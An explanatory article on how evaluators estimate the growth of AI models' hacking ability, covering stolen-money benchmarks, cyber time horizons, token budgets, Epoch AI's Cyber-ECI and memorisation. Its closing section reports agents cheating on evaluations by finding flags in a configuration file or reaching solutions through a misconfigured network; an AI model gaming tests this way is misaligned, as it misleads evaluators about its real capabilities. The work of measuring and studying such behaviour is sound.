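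Release dates also add uncertainty, especially over short periods, because companies choose when to release a model for reasons unrelated to its capability. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, from the much stronger April 2026 release. If Anthropic had released the stronger version a month later, the same 6.3 doublings would have taken 5.4 months instead of 4.4, and the doubling time since Opus 4.5 would be about 0.9 months instead of 0.7. Over the full year of the original study, a month's delay at the end would only change the doubling time from 1.3 months to 1.4.

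Finally, the interval can't show whether growth was steady, came in jumps or had begun to slow, because every redraw is fitted with a straight line on the logarithmic scale. It also describes only the period in which the models came out. Extending the line beyond that period requires assuming separately that growth will continue at the same rate.

### How far the line can be extended

That assumption fails quickly for stolen money. A doubling time of 0.7 months means growth of 2^(12/0.7), or about 145,000-fold, in a year, which would take revenue from Mythos Preview's $35 million to more than $5 trillion. About three and a half months after Mythos Preview's release, revenue would pass the $1.1 billion that real thieves took in all of Huang and colleagues' cases. Smart contracts secure more than $100 billion in crypto assets, according to OpenAI figures reported in Help Net Security's *Open-source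 benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* (2026). Revenue would reach $100 billion about eight months after the release, in December 2026.

Such growth is impossible on the benchmark itself, because the 12 contracts held a limited amount of money. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, so a later model can't raise the success rate, but it could earn more by draining the contracts more thoroughly, as Opus 4.5 did with FPC, until the funds ran out. At the 0.7-month rate, the total would double again to $70 million in three weeks, which would require another $35 million from the same contracts.

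Xiao and colleagues said in 2025 that they expected the doubling to level off eventually. In the update, Cheng and colleagues responded that the plateau had evidently not arrived. That fairly described the revenue up to Mythos Preview, but the same results leave almost no room for further growth on these 12 contracts. If the next models also take about $35 million, the curve will flatten even if their hacking skill is still improving.

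To follow the trend further, evaluators need new contracts that the best models can't yet fully exploit. They also have to run older models on the same contracts. Otherwise, a rise in revenue could simply mean that the contracts thieves attacked that year held more money.

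## How is growth in task length estimated?

A time horizon measures task length in human expert time, so it doesn't depend on how much money a target holds. METR, a research non-profit, developed the measure for software engineering tasks. The software engineer Sean Peters applied it to hacking in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), and AISI and the Australian non-profit Lyptus Research have since made more careful estimates. Evaluators first turn each model's successes and failures into a horizon, then draw a growth line through the horizons of the best models.

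### From successes and failures to a horizon

Evaluators begin by giving every task a length, either by timing experts or by asking them for an estimate. They then run a model on all the tasks. A typical model solves most of the short tasks and few of the long ones, with a wide range in between where it sometimes succeeds. Evaluators summarise this pattern with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

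*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how steeply *P* falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero, so *P* is one half. A program searches for the values of *H* and *b* that make the model's actual results most likely.

On this curve, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−*b*), which is almost exactly one half for a slope of 0.7. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour has odds of 1 to 1 at that length. At 30 minutes its odds are about 2 to 1, a 67% chance of success, and at 15 minutes they are about 4 to 1, or 80%. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Its chance of success falls to 33% at two hours and 11% at eight.

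For any slope, the 80% horizon is

*H*₈₀ = *H* × 2^(−ln 4 / *b*).

With a slope of 1.4, twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon instead of a quarter. If all the models have the same slope, both horizons have the same doubling time. AISI's November 2025 estimate was 8 months for both. But a reader who compares the length of one group's 80% horizon with that of another's 50% horizon could mistake a difference in definition for a fourfold difference in skill.

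The curve comes from item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who took different exams. As Peters explains, the theory assigns an ability to each student and a difficulty to each question, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two. METR's main innovation was to measure a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a human expert would take, and an agent may take far more or less time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend lines, therefore warns against reading a three-hour horizon as the ability to work alone for three hours. A horizon curve also can't show when an agent goes wrong within a task. Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that METR's data would fit a simple model in which an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human work, and later concluded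 that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a horizon curve can't show whether the risk falls. If some tasks of each length are hard and others easy, nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Average success then falls more slowly with length than the simple model predicts, even if the risk stays constant within each task.

### The line through the best models

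Evaluators fit the growth line the same way Xiao and colleagues did for stolen money, but they normally use only models that were among the most capable at release. Otherwise, a run of cheap, weaker models could flatten the line while the best models were still improving.

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks doubled every 196 days, or about 6.4 months, from 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223 days). Using the same method and tasks but counting only from 2023, it estimates a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months (107 to 161 days). A single straight line over the whole period therefore misses some acceleration, while a line over the recent period is based on fewer models.

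### From six minutes to three hours

Peters ran nine models on 552 tasks from five sets, ranging from terminal commands that take a second to Cybench challenges that took the fastest human team a day. He fitted the trend to the seven models that were state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. The 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months, and the best models reached a horizon of 6 minutes. At the time, the longest horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about an hour.

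Peters presented this as a rough research note, and it had clear weaknesses. Each model had one attempt per task and could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times on a capture-the-flag challenge. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than its larger relative o3. Peters attributed this to chance, since few tasks took longer than ten minutes and a handful of lucky successes could move a model's curve. GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't operate as agents, so he gave them zero on every capture-the-flag task.

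In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) set out a plan with Jack Payne to fix these problems by using three to five runs per task, time estimates from a security professional, and long tasks based on flaws in real software instead of competition puzzles. The work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, which published its study in 2026. Peters reported on the funding site Manifund that the study cost about $70,000, of which roughly $10,000 went to the experts.

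The Lyptus study uses 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, with task lengths that ten offensive-security professionals helped calibrate. It estimates a doubling time of 9.8 months for the best models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024, according to passages Clark quotes in *Import AI 452*. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of the leading models in the study, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

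Calculating from the endpoints alone gives a similar doubling time for the long period. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 30 seconds, so the rise to 3.2 hours is roughly 380-fold, or 8.6 doublings in a little over six years, which is one every 8.7 months. The fitted doubling time of 9.8 months is longer because the two newest models lie above the fitted line. Only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 represent the years before 2024, so the fitted figure depends heavily on how well the test measured models that could barely use a command line.

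### What the human times change

Growth alone cannot explain the gap between 6 minutes and 3 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a horizon of 3.2 hours in February 2026 implies a little over an hour in June 2025, about ten times what Peters measured for the best models that month. Better prompting and larger budgets may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from differences in the lengths the studies assigned to their tasks.

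For each Cybench challenge, Peters used the time taken by the first team to solve it, and he anchored many of his other estimates to those times. The first team in a global competition is much faster than a typical professional. When a reader of his note pointed this out, Peters agreed that it could account for a large part of the gap between his horizons and METR's.

If every label is too short by the same factor, only the level of the trend is wrong. For example, if each task really takes an expert ten times as long as its label, every model's horizon is also ten times as long. All the points move up the logarithmic scale by the same distance, so the doubling time doesn't change. This is why evaluators tend to trust the slope more than the level. *Think Fast* (2026) supports them with evidence from outside hacking. It estimated horizons for questions that models answer without writing out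 any reasoning, and the doubling time held up when only questions with real human solve times were included.

The slope does change if the errors differ between short and long tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an anonymous summary of the Lyptus study, lists the range of task lengths in each benchmark, and five of the benchmarks also appear in Peters's pilot:

| Benchmark | Task lengths in Peters's pilot | Task lengths in the Lyptus study |
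|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

The short tasks became much longer, while the longest ones changed little or became shorter. Part of this may reflect which tasks Lyptus kept, since it used about half as many. Either way, the narrower range of task lengths makes growth since 2019 look slower, because the new labels raise the estimates for early models, which could manage only short tasks, far more than those for recent models.

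That probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Peters's doubling time of 5 months is close to Lyptus's 5.7, but Peters's trend starts in 2019, and Lyptus's figure for a trend starting then is 9.8 months. On Peters's line, a 6-minute horizon in mid-2025 implies that GPT-2's horizon was about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than any task in the test. Lyptus's estimate for GPT-2, 30 seconds, is within the range of its tasks. The slope over recent years, when the best models were working on tasks of minutes to hours, should depend less on the labels for one-second commands.

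### AISI's estimates

AISI doesn't publish its tasks, which cover skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The later figure is for the 80% horizon since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The shorter doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that growth nearly doubled in speed between the two estimates, because a few strong new models can change the slope of a short series considerably. Lyptus's two figures also show how much a later starting date alone can change the estimate.

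AISI estimates the uncertainty in each model's horizon with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the tasks and then the attempts at each chosen task. It calculates a new 80% horizon from each of 1,000 resamples, and the middle 95% of these horizons form the outer band around the model's horizon.

The two levels matter because attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. Suppose a model attempts six tasks five times each. It solves three of them every time and never solves the other three, so its success rate is 50%. Treating the 30 attempts as independent would give a standard error (how far the rate would typically vary by chance) of about 9 percentage points. But another sample of six tasks could easily have included two or four that the model solves. Redrawing whole tasks accounts for this variation and raises the standard error to about 20 points.

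AISI also repeated the growth estimate leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or yearly growth of 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold, so no single model accounts for the trend. This range is probably narrower than a confidence interval would be, because every fit uses the same tasks, human times and token limit. An error in any of those would affect all the fits.

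The human times are the most obvious possible source of error. AISI has only a few timed attempts at its longest tasks, and experts' guesses could be further off for a ten-hour task than for a ten-minute one. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon doubles about 3.2 times in 15 months. If tasks near the newest models' horizons took people half as long as labelled, while the labels of shorter tasks were right, there would be one fewer doubling in that period and the doubling time would be about 6.8 months.

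METR's results for software provide some independent support. AISI calculated from them that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024, or every 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. The software and cyber estimates use separate tasks and human times but many of the same models, so their agreement is better evidence of the models' general progress than of progress in hacking in particular.

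| Estimate | Models released | Success level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, by AISI's calculation | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

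### How the token budget changes the answer

Lyptus's main results use a limit of 2 million tokens per task, close to AISI's 2.5 million. An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was close to solving it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it use 10 million tokens. That 3.4-fold increase equals ten months of progress at Lyptus's faster rate.

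Some of the increase may come from retrying tasks rather than from the larger token budget. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. The model got a second attempt at those tasks as well as more tokens, and it would have solved some of them even at the old limit. Its successes were not rerun, so none could become failures. Rerunning every task at 10 million tokens would separate the two effects.

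McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, avoid this problem by running each attempt with a very large budget and recording how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at any smaller budget is the share of attempts that succeeded within that budget, so one set of runs gives the whole curve of success against tokens. They tested ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and a limit of 50 million tokens, 20 times AISI's usual allowance. All ten models' success rates were still rising at the limit, so the tests didn't reveal the most that any of them could do.

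The newer models in that comparison solved harder tasks, solved them more consistently from one attempt to the next, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. A model that uses fewer tokens per task can do more work within a fixed token budget, such as 2.5 million, so part of the growth in AISI's horizons may be growth in efficiency.

A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time the task takes a person. Roughly, agents needed thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one. The limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore starts to constrain agents at about the task length where the best models were being tested.

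A low token limit has little effect on older models' results. AISI found that, until recently, many models stopped making progress early and a larger budget rarely changed their results. The limit lowers the newest models' results the most, so applying the same low limit to every model makes growth look slower. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, but this conversion is only illustrative, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period and AISI fitted its later curves differently. As of AISI's latest post on 26 October 2026, the blog that carries these estimates had no newer doubling time.

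The right budget depends on the attacker and on the price of tokens, which keeps falling. A criminal group with little money may be closer to the low limit and a government to the high one. For estimating growth, it matters more that every model gets the same budget and that the budget is large enough not to hold back the best models. AISI's low limit is the same for every model but holds back the best ones, so the 4.7-month estimate probably understates growth in what the models could do with ample resources.

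### Running out of long tasks

AISI kept the token limit partly because, without it, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

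Fitting a logistic curve can locate a model's horizon, the task length at which success falls to 80%, only if the model sometimes fails and fails more often on longer tasks. If the model never fails, a longer horizon always fits the results at least as well as a shorter one, so the best-fitting horizon is infinite. If there are a few scattered failures, the fit produces an estimate, but a small change in the results can change it enormously.

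Six tasks are also too few to distinguish reliably between very different horizons. If each task takes eight hours and the slope is 0.7, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours has a 26% chance of solving all six in one attempt each. A model with an 80% horizon of 64 hours has an 83% chance. The second model is three doublings ahead, which is more than a year of progress at 4.7 months per doubling, but it is only about three times as likely to get a perfect score. Repeating the attempts helps less than it seems to, because the six tasks might suit AI models well. The bootstrap can't correct for this either, since resampling six perfect results always gives perfect results.

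This is why the upper ends of AISI's bands for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are so high. Both models clearly exceeded the earlier trend, but the test can't show by how much. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's later analysis addresses the missing upper limit with a penalised fit, which treats extreme curves as less likely and so always gives a finite horizon. The result depends partly on how strong a penalty the evaluators choose. With this method, AISI estimates that the 80% horizon at the frontier rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget grows from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The 14-hour estimate is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May 2026. Lyptus's estimate of 10.5 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex also exceeds the longest task in Lyptus's suite, which takes about 6.8 hours. Both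 estimates therefore extrapolate the fitted curve to task lengths at which nobody has tested the models.

The lower figure also seems inconsistent with AISI's other results. Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more under the 2.5-million-token limit, which suggests an 80% horizon well above 2 hours. The 2-hour figure may describe the overall trend rather than Mythos Preview itself. Alternatively, the model may have failed often enough on medium-length tasks to lower its fitted curve, which would mean that human time was a poor guide to difficulty for the longest tasks. In either case, estimates of horizons beyond a few hours are rough.

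METR's fitting rule leaves out models with a 50% horizon of more than 16 hours, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows the same rule. This keeps unreliable points from skewing the trend line, but it also excludes the strongest models. If those models have sped up growth, the fitted doubling time won't reflect it until METR has enough longer tasks to measure them.

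## Why do the growth rates differ, and can the tests be combined?

The trends in stolen money and in task length draw on many of the same models, but over a year they imply about 600-fold growth in stolen money and 4-fold to 6-fold growth in recent task lengths.

| Estimate | What it measures | Limit per task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated dollars | Best of 8 attempts, 60 minutes each | 1.3 months | 600-fold |
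| AISI, since late 2024 | Task length at 80% success | 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Task length at 50% success | 2 million tokens | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | Task length at 50% success | 2 million tokens | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |

### Dollars and hours

These figures are compatible, because two measures of the same improvement can grow at very different rates. If a cube's sides double in length every three months, its volume doubles every month. Revenue and time horizon may be related in a similar way. At the published rates, revenue doubled about 9.2 times a year and AISI's time horizon about 2.6 times, so each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly a 12-fold rise in revenue.

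Revenue rises so steeply because a few contracts hold most of the money. In a dollar total, the $3.5 million that Opus 4.5 took from FPC counts as much as about 160 thefts of $22,000. A time-horizon fit treats each attempt at a task as one success or failure, so a single 12-hour task can't outweigh all the others in this way.

Comparing both studies by the odds of success removes part of the gap. The odds of exploiting a SCONE-bench contract doubled about every 2.0 months. In a time-horizon fit with a slope of 0.7, the odds of solving any given task double whenever the horizon doubles, which AISI estimates happens every 4.7 months. In odds, the SCONE-bench trend is about 2.4 times as fast as AISI's, instead of 3.6 times.

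The number of attempts may explain some of the remaining difference in growth rates. Suppose a model's chance of exploiting each contract in a single attempt rises from 10% to 30%. Its success rate triples, and its odds of success rise about 4-fold. If it gets eight independent attempts, its success rate rises from 57% to 94%, which is only a 1.7-fold increase, but its odds rise about 12-fold. Extra attempts can therefore make growth look faster when it is measured in odds and slower when it is measured in success rates.

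### Different models, different limits

The studies also chose their models differently. Cheng and colleagues plotted only Anthropic's models in the update to SCONE-bench, while AISI and Lyptus fitted their lines to the best models from any company. A single company's models don't always improve from one release to the next. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 built working exploits for 7 of 898 flaws, compared with 15 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The newer model often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. That dip would appear in a line through all of Anthropic's models but not in one through the best models at each date.

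Time limits affect old and new models unequally, as token limits do. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours. The tenfold gap between the two models at two hours would therefore be wider with a longer limit.

A time limit also favours models that run on fast servers. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) instead allows every model 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley point out that the number of turns varied about eightfold between models under ExploitGym's two-hour limit. Most of that spread comes from Opus 4.7, which stopped after an average of 14 minutes. By Wang and colleagues' averages, the fastest model made about 2.6 times as many calls per minute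 as the slowest, so server speed could still distort a comparison, but by much less than the eightfold figure suggests.

### How the Cyber-ECI works

A composite index tries to get round these differences by giving each test its own difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch AI's indices, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

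score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two general benchmarks have the same difficulty but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on the shallow one, and only about 13 on the steep one.

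The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them through shared tests. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, while model B scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 88%. If both slopes are 1, a score of 50% means that ability equals difficulty, and 88% means that ability is 2 points higher. B is therefore 2 points above A, the hard test is 2 points harder than the easy one, and C is 4 points above A. The formula predicts that C would score 98% on the easy test.

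Real scores never fit together this neatly, so a program searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that brings the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. The same fit can include tests that allow different numbers of attempts, because a test that allows sixteen attempts gets a lower difficulty. This works only if each test gives every model the same number of attempts.

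Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the makers have to choose the scale. Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI used about fifteen cyber benchmarks for the June 2026 version of the Cyber-ECI. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes the current procedure, which adds 34 cyber benchmarks to those in the general index and fits them all together. The program then holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from its cyber scores alone. To get a 90% interval, it resamples each model's scores with replacement and repeats the estimate 2,000 times. The interval includes the uncertainty from which tests a model happened to take, which the bootstrap for stolen money omits.

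The Cyber-ECI cannot show whether hacking ability doubles every 1.3 months or every 4.7. Epoch AI fixes two models at 130 and 150, so the index shows a rise of 20 points between them however much hacking ability really grew. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that its domain indices can't measure long-term growth. They can show when a model is well above or below the others, and Epoch AI used the Cyber-ECI to check this for Mythos Preview.

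### What the tests contribute

Some tasks in these tests are impossible, so Epoch AI divides each score by the highest score it thinks a model could reach. That maximum is 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym, because ExploitGym's developers privately estimated that 60–70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym are 17% of the 898 tasks, but 27% of the 584 that Epoch AI treats as possible. Across all of Wang and colleagues' runs, models exploited 239 different tasks, which proves only that at least 27% of the 898 are possible.

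Epoch AI found that any maximum of 50% or more for ExploitGym gives similar results, because the adjustment raises all low scores by nearly the same factor. The choice of maximum matters more when scores are high. A score of 90% on CyberGym means odds of 9 to 1 if the maximum is 100%, but 18 to 1 if it is 95%. Epoch AI suspects that even 95% is too high and that the best models have essentially saturated the test.

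ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress through 16 steps, which Lee and Brumley group into five levels. For three of the models, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each level in the main set-up, counting the best of three attempts. The sandbox is a barrier in the browser engine that limits the damage a flaw can do.

| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
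|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gains some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gains some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

(The total of 21 flaws that Cheng and colleagues give for the last level also includes runs in which the program prompted the model to keep going.)

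The size of Mythos Preview's lead depends on the level. It triggered 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5 but gained control outside the sandbox on ten times as many. CyberGym tests only whether a model can trigger a flaw, the level at which the models are closest. A test that counted only complete exploits would give nearly every earlier model zero, so it would not measure their progress. Epoch AI avoids this by using the average share of the 16 steps that a model completes.

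The choice of tests also affects how much weight each kind gets. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones gives it twice the influence. The Cyber-ECI includes AISI's capture-the-flag challenges as four separate benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty. A model that is good at AISI's style of challenge could therefore gain more from them than if they counted as one test.

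### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the Cyber-ECI trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a 7-month lead corresponds to tasks about 2.8 times as long, with a range of 1.6 to 6.8 times across the 90% interval.

That lead varies between tests and types of task, which a single number doesn't show. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Wang and colleagues also counted runs in which a model exploited a different flaw, which brings the totals to 226 and 210. GPT-5.5 did better on the tasks from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with 22 successes to 12. ExploitBench shows a much larger gap between the models. An index with more tests like ExploitGym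 would probably put them closer together.

Comparisons of the models in spring 2026 often used results from a weaker version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had allowed some testing on an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through its development, before giving selected organisations a stronger version in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers the early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had cast doubt on Anthropic's estimate that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to catch up.

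AISI then tested the stronger version, which completed The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. These results alone are weak evidence of a gap, because two equally good models would differ by at least three successes on The Last Ones about a quarter of the time. The case for a large lead in exploitation rests more on ExploitBench.

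Mixing up the versions also changes the growth estimate. If a chart showed the early version's results under the name Mythos Preview, the model would appear about 3 months ahead of the trend (like GPT-5.5) instead of 7. Evaluators therefore need to record the checkpoint they tested as well as the model's name.

### A jump or a faster trend?

Results from later models can show whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or part of a faster trend. Their lead over the old trend would stay about the same after a jump, but would keep growing if progress had sped up. Suppose progress doubled in speed in April 2026, when Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead. The best model six months later would be 13 months ahead, rather than 7 after a one-off jump.

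Two or three models are too few to distinguish these cases, especially if they come out together. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so they provide almost no evidence about the slope after April, however far above the line they are. A model released in October would help, but not enough by itself. If its interval were as wide as Mythos Preview's, from 3 to 13 months, it would be hard to tell a lead of 7 months from one of 13.

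Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well their method detects a change of pace. They fitted two straight lines, joined at an automatically chosen point, to the best models' abilities and compared the slopes. When the simulated pace doubled for all models, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no change. If real accelerations occurred in one period out of five and the method detected them all, about 60% of its alarms would still be false. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

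There is better evidence that growth sped up with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that its general index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Successive models from different companies followed the faster trend, and the change had a plausible technical cause. The rate also agrees with a separate measure, METR's time horizon for software. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of that time horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's own results.

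The evidence on hacking since April is more mixed. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks by the security company Irregular. That fits a jump followed by ordinary progress, but two months is too short to rule out a faster trend.

By December the best models had improved further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved its hardest cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted route to success. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI sees no sign that the acceleration since April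 will slow.

The result makes it much less likely that Mythos Preview was an isolated peak, but it can't provide a growth rate. On a single range with one final goal, a modest gain in ability can take the success rate from 0% to 100%. The range was also easier than its designers intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. To measure the growth rate, evaluators would need to run the models released between April and December on tests that none of them fully solves.

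### Finding flaws and paying for the search

The evidence for a jump applies mainly to exploitation. Epoch AI is much less sure of a jump in discovery, because the most striking evidence for it is a count of reported flaws, which depends on how hard people look as well as how good the models are.

Epoch AI tracks high and critical-severity flaws published by 21 major software makers and open-source projects. The monthly record was about 490 before the announcement of Mythos Preview, but the count reached about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* shows that such flaws across all organisations rose from 2,561 in April to 8,492 in October. Treating this count as a measure of skill would give a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

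But spending rose at the same time. Through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. If organisations spend four times as much on searching and the models find the same number of flaws per dollar, the total rises fourfold. Epoch AI therefore thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search.

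Publication habits also affect the count. Each flaw is dated by when an organisation published it, which may be well after someone found it. In February 2024, the developers of Linux began registering flaws in their own software, and they then published thousands that they had already fixed. This raised the totals without any change in hacking skill. Similarly, the slight fall in severe flaws in November 2026, to 7,995, doesn't mean the models had become worse at finding them.

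Other evidence suggests that models were already good at discovery. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small, openly available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined their code. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

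A fairer test would give old and new models the same code and budget. The closest test Epoch AI found is a private Anthropic benchmark in which models look for flaws in open-source programs and then try to exploit them. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, so Mythos Preview's odds of success were about twice as high. This suggests that discovery improved, but by much less than the tenfold rise in working exploits between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym.

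## How does memorisation inflate a trend, and by how much?

Scores can rise because models have seen more of a test's answers, as well as because they have become more skilled. How much this distorts the trend depends on how the answers reach the models and which models they reach.

### Where the answers come from

After a capture-the-flag contest, competitors and organisers usually publish write-ups that explain step by step how to solve each challenge and often include the flag. These write-ups may be among the huge amounts of text used in pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training.

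Developers can also deliberately train a model on hacking tasks at a later stage. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers now use capture-the-flag platforms to train agents as well as to test them. One small model in the survey learned from 300 write-ups of challenges on the practice site Hack The Box. Cybench took some of its tasks from a contest that Hack The Box ran.

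An agent can also find the answer during the test, either on the web or in files the evaluator left accessible. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, call this solution contamination. Unlike memorisation, it can happen even when the task is newer than the model. CAISI discovered, for example, that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* describes a test whose network settings blocked most of the web but not the code-sharing site where the model could reach a solution.

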